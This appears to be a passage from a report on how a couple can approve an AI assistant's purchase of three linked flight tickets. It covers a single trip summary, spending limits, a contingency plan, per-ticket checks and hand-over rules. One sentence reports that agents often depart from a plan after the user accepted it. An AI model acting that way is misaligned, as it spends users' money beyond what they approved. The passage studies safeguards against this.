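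A complete summary contains far more than five pieces of information, so the couple could easily miss one. Software should first check everything it can, including whether each flight lands before the next one leaves, whether the airports match, and whether the names match the passports. The assistant also checks the entry rules for each passport on official sites, and each seller's rules on AI agents. The couple can then concentrate on what only they know, such as the day they meant to travel.

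The summary should put each flight on its own line, for example "Thursday 4 March, 18:00, Chicago O'Hare to London Heathrow, arriving Friday 5 March, 08:00". It should then list both travellers' names, any visas they need, the refund terms, the risk of separate tickets and the total cost of $2,300. Reading it might take five minutes. Before showing the summary, the assistant could also ask "On what date do you need to be in Delhi?" and compare the answer with the booking. This takes 15 seconds and is closer to a read-back than an "Approve" button is, because the couple have to supply the date themselves. Nobody seems to have tested this with booking assistants.

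The approval should cover all three tickets together, up to a fixed total. Similarly, when several actions need joint approval, the simulated user in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* permits none of them if the request leaves one out. Any change to a date, airport, name or fare condition should cancel the approval. The payment software has to enforce this, because agents often depart from a plan after the user has accepted it. Such departures made up 11.5% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues found on Reddit.

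The summary also needs a contingency plan. The couple could decide in advance that if the Delhi flight sells out, the assistant may spend up to $300 more on another one. If that fails and they don't answer, it should cancel any refundable tickets an hour before the free cancellation period ends.

Within those limits, the assistant may search, hold seats and buy the tickets in the safest order. After each purchase, it checks the ticket number, names, date and airports on the airline's own site before buying the next ticket. Each check takes about two minutes, and the next flight could sell out in that time, but a mistake on one ticket costs much less than the same mistake on three.

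| Step | Failure it addresses | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Go through each booking without paying | Hidden fees or a seller that bars AI agents | Up to an hour of the assistant's time |
| Check times, airports, names and entry rules | Flights the travellers can't all take | A few minutes of the assistant's time |
| Approve one summary of the whole trip | A wrong date or an unwanted risk | About 5 minutes |
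| Agree on a contingency plan | An incomplete trip while the couple are asleep | 1 minute |
| Check each ticket in the airline's record | A payment without a valid ticket | About 2 minutes per ticket |

If the couple don't reply to the summary, the assistant buys nothing. It can use free holds and send one reminder before the first hold expires. Once that hold expires, it has to check the fares again and prepare a new summary, because the old one may be out of date.

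The assistant hands the booking over to the couple when a seller bars AI agents, the bank blocks the card or a ticket hasn't appeared after half an hour. The couple need the booking references, the amounts already paid, when each free cancellation period ends and the airline's phone number. They also need to know whether the last payment might have gone through, so they don't pay for the same seats again.

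Case C has the most support from tests with AI. Researchers have measured how agents plan trips, recover from lost payment confirmations and ask people for approval, and companies have demonstrated a payment tied to the customer's approval of one flight. The use of a single summary for three sellers is still supported only by analogy. If couples miss errors as often as the tower controllers did, they would overlook more than a third of the wrong details, so the software has to check the summary before they read it.
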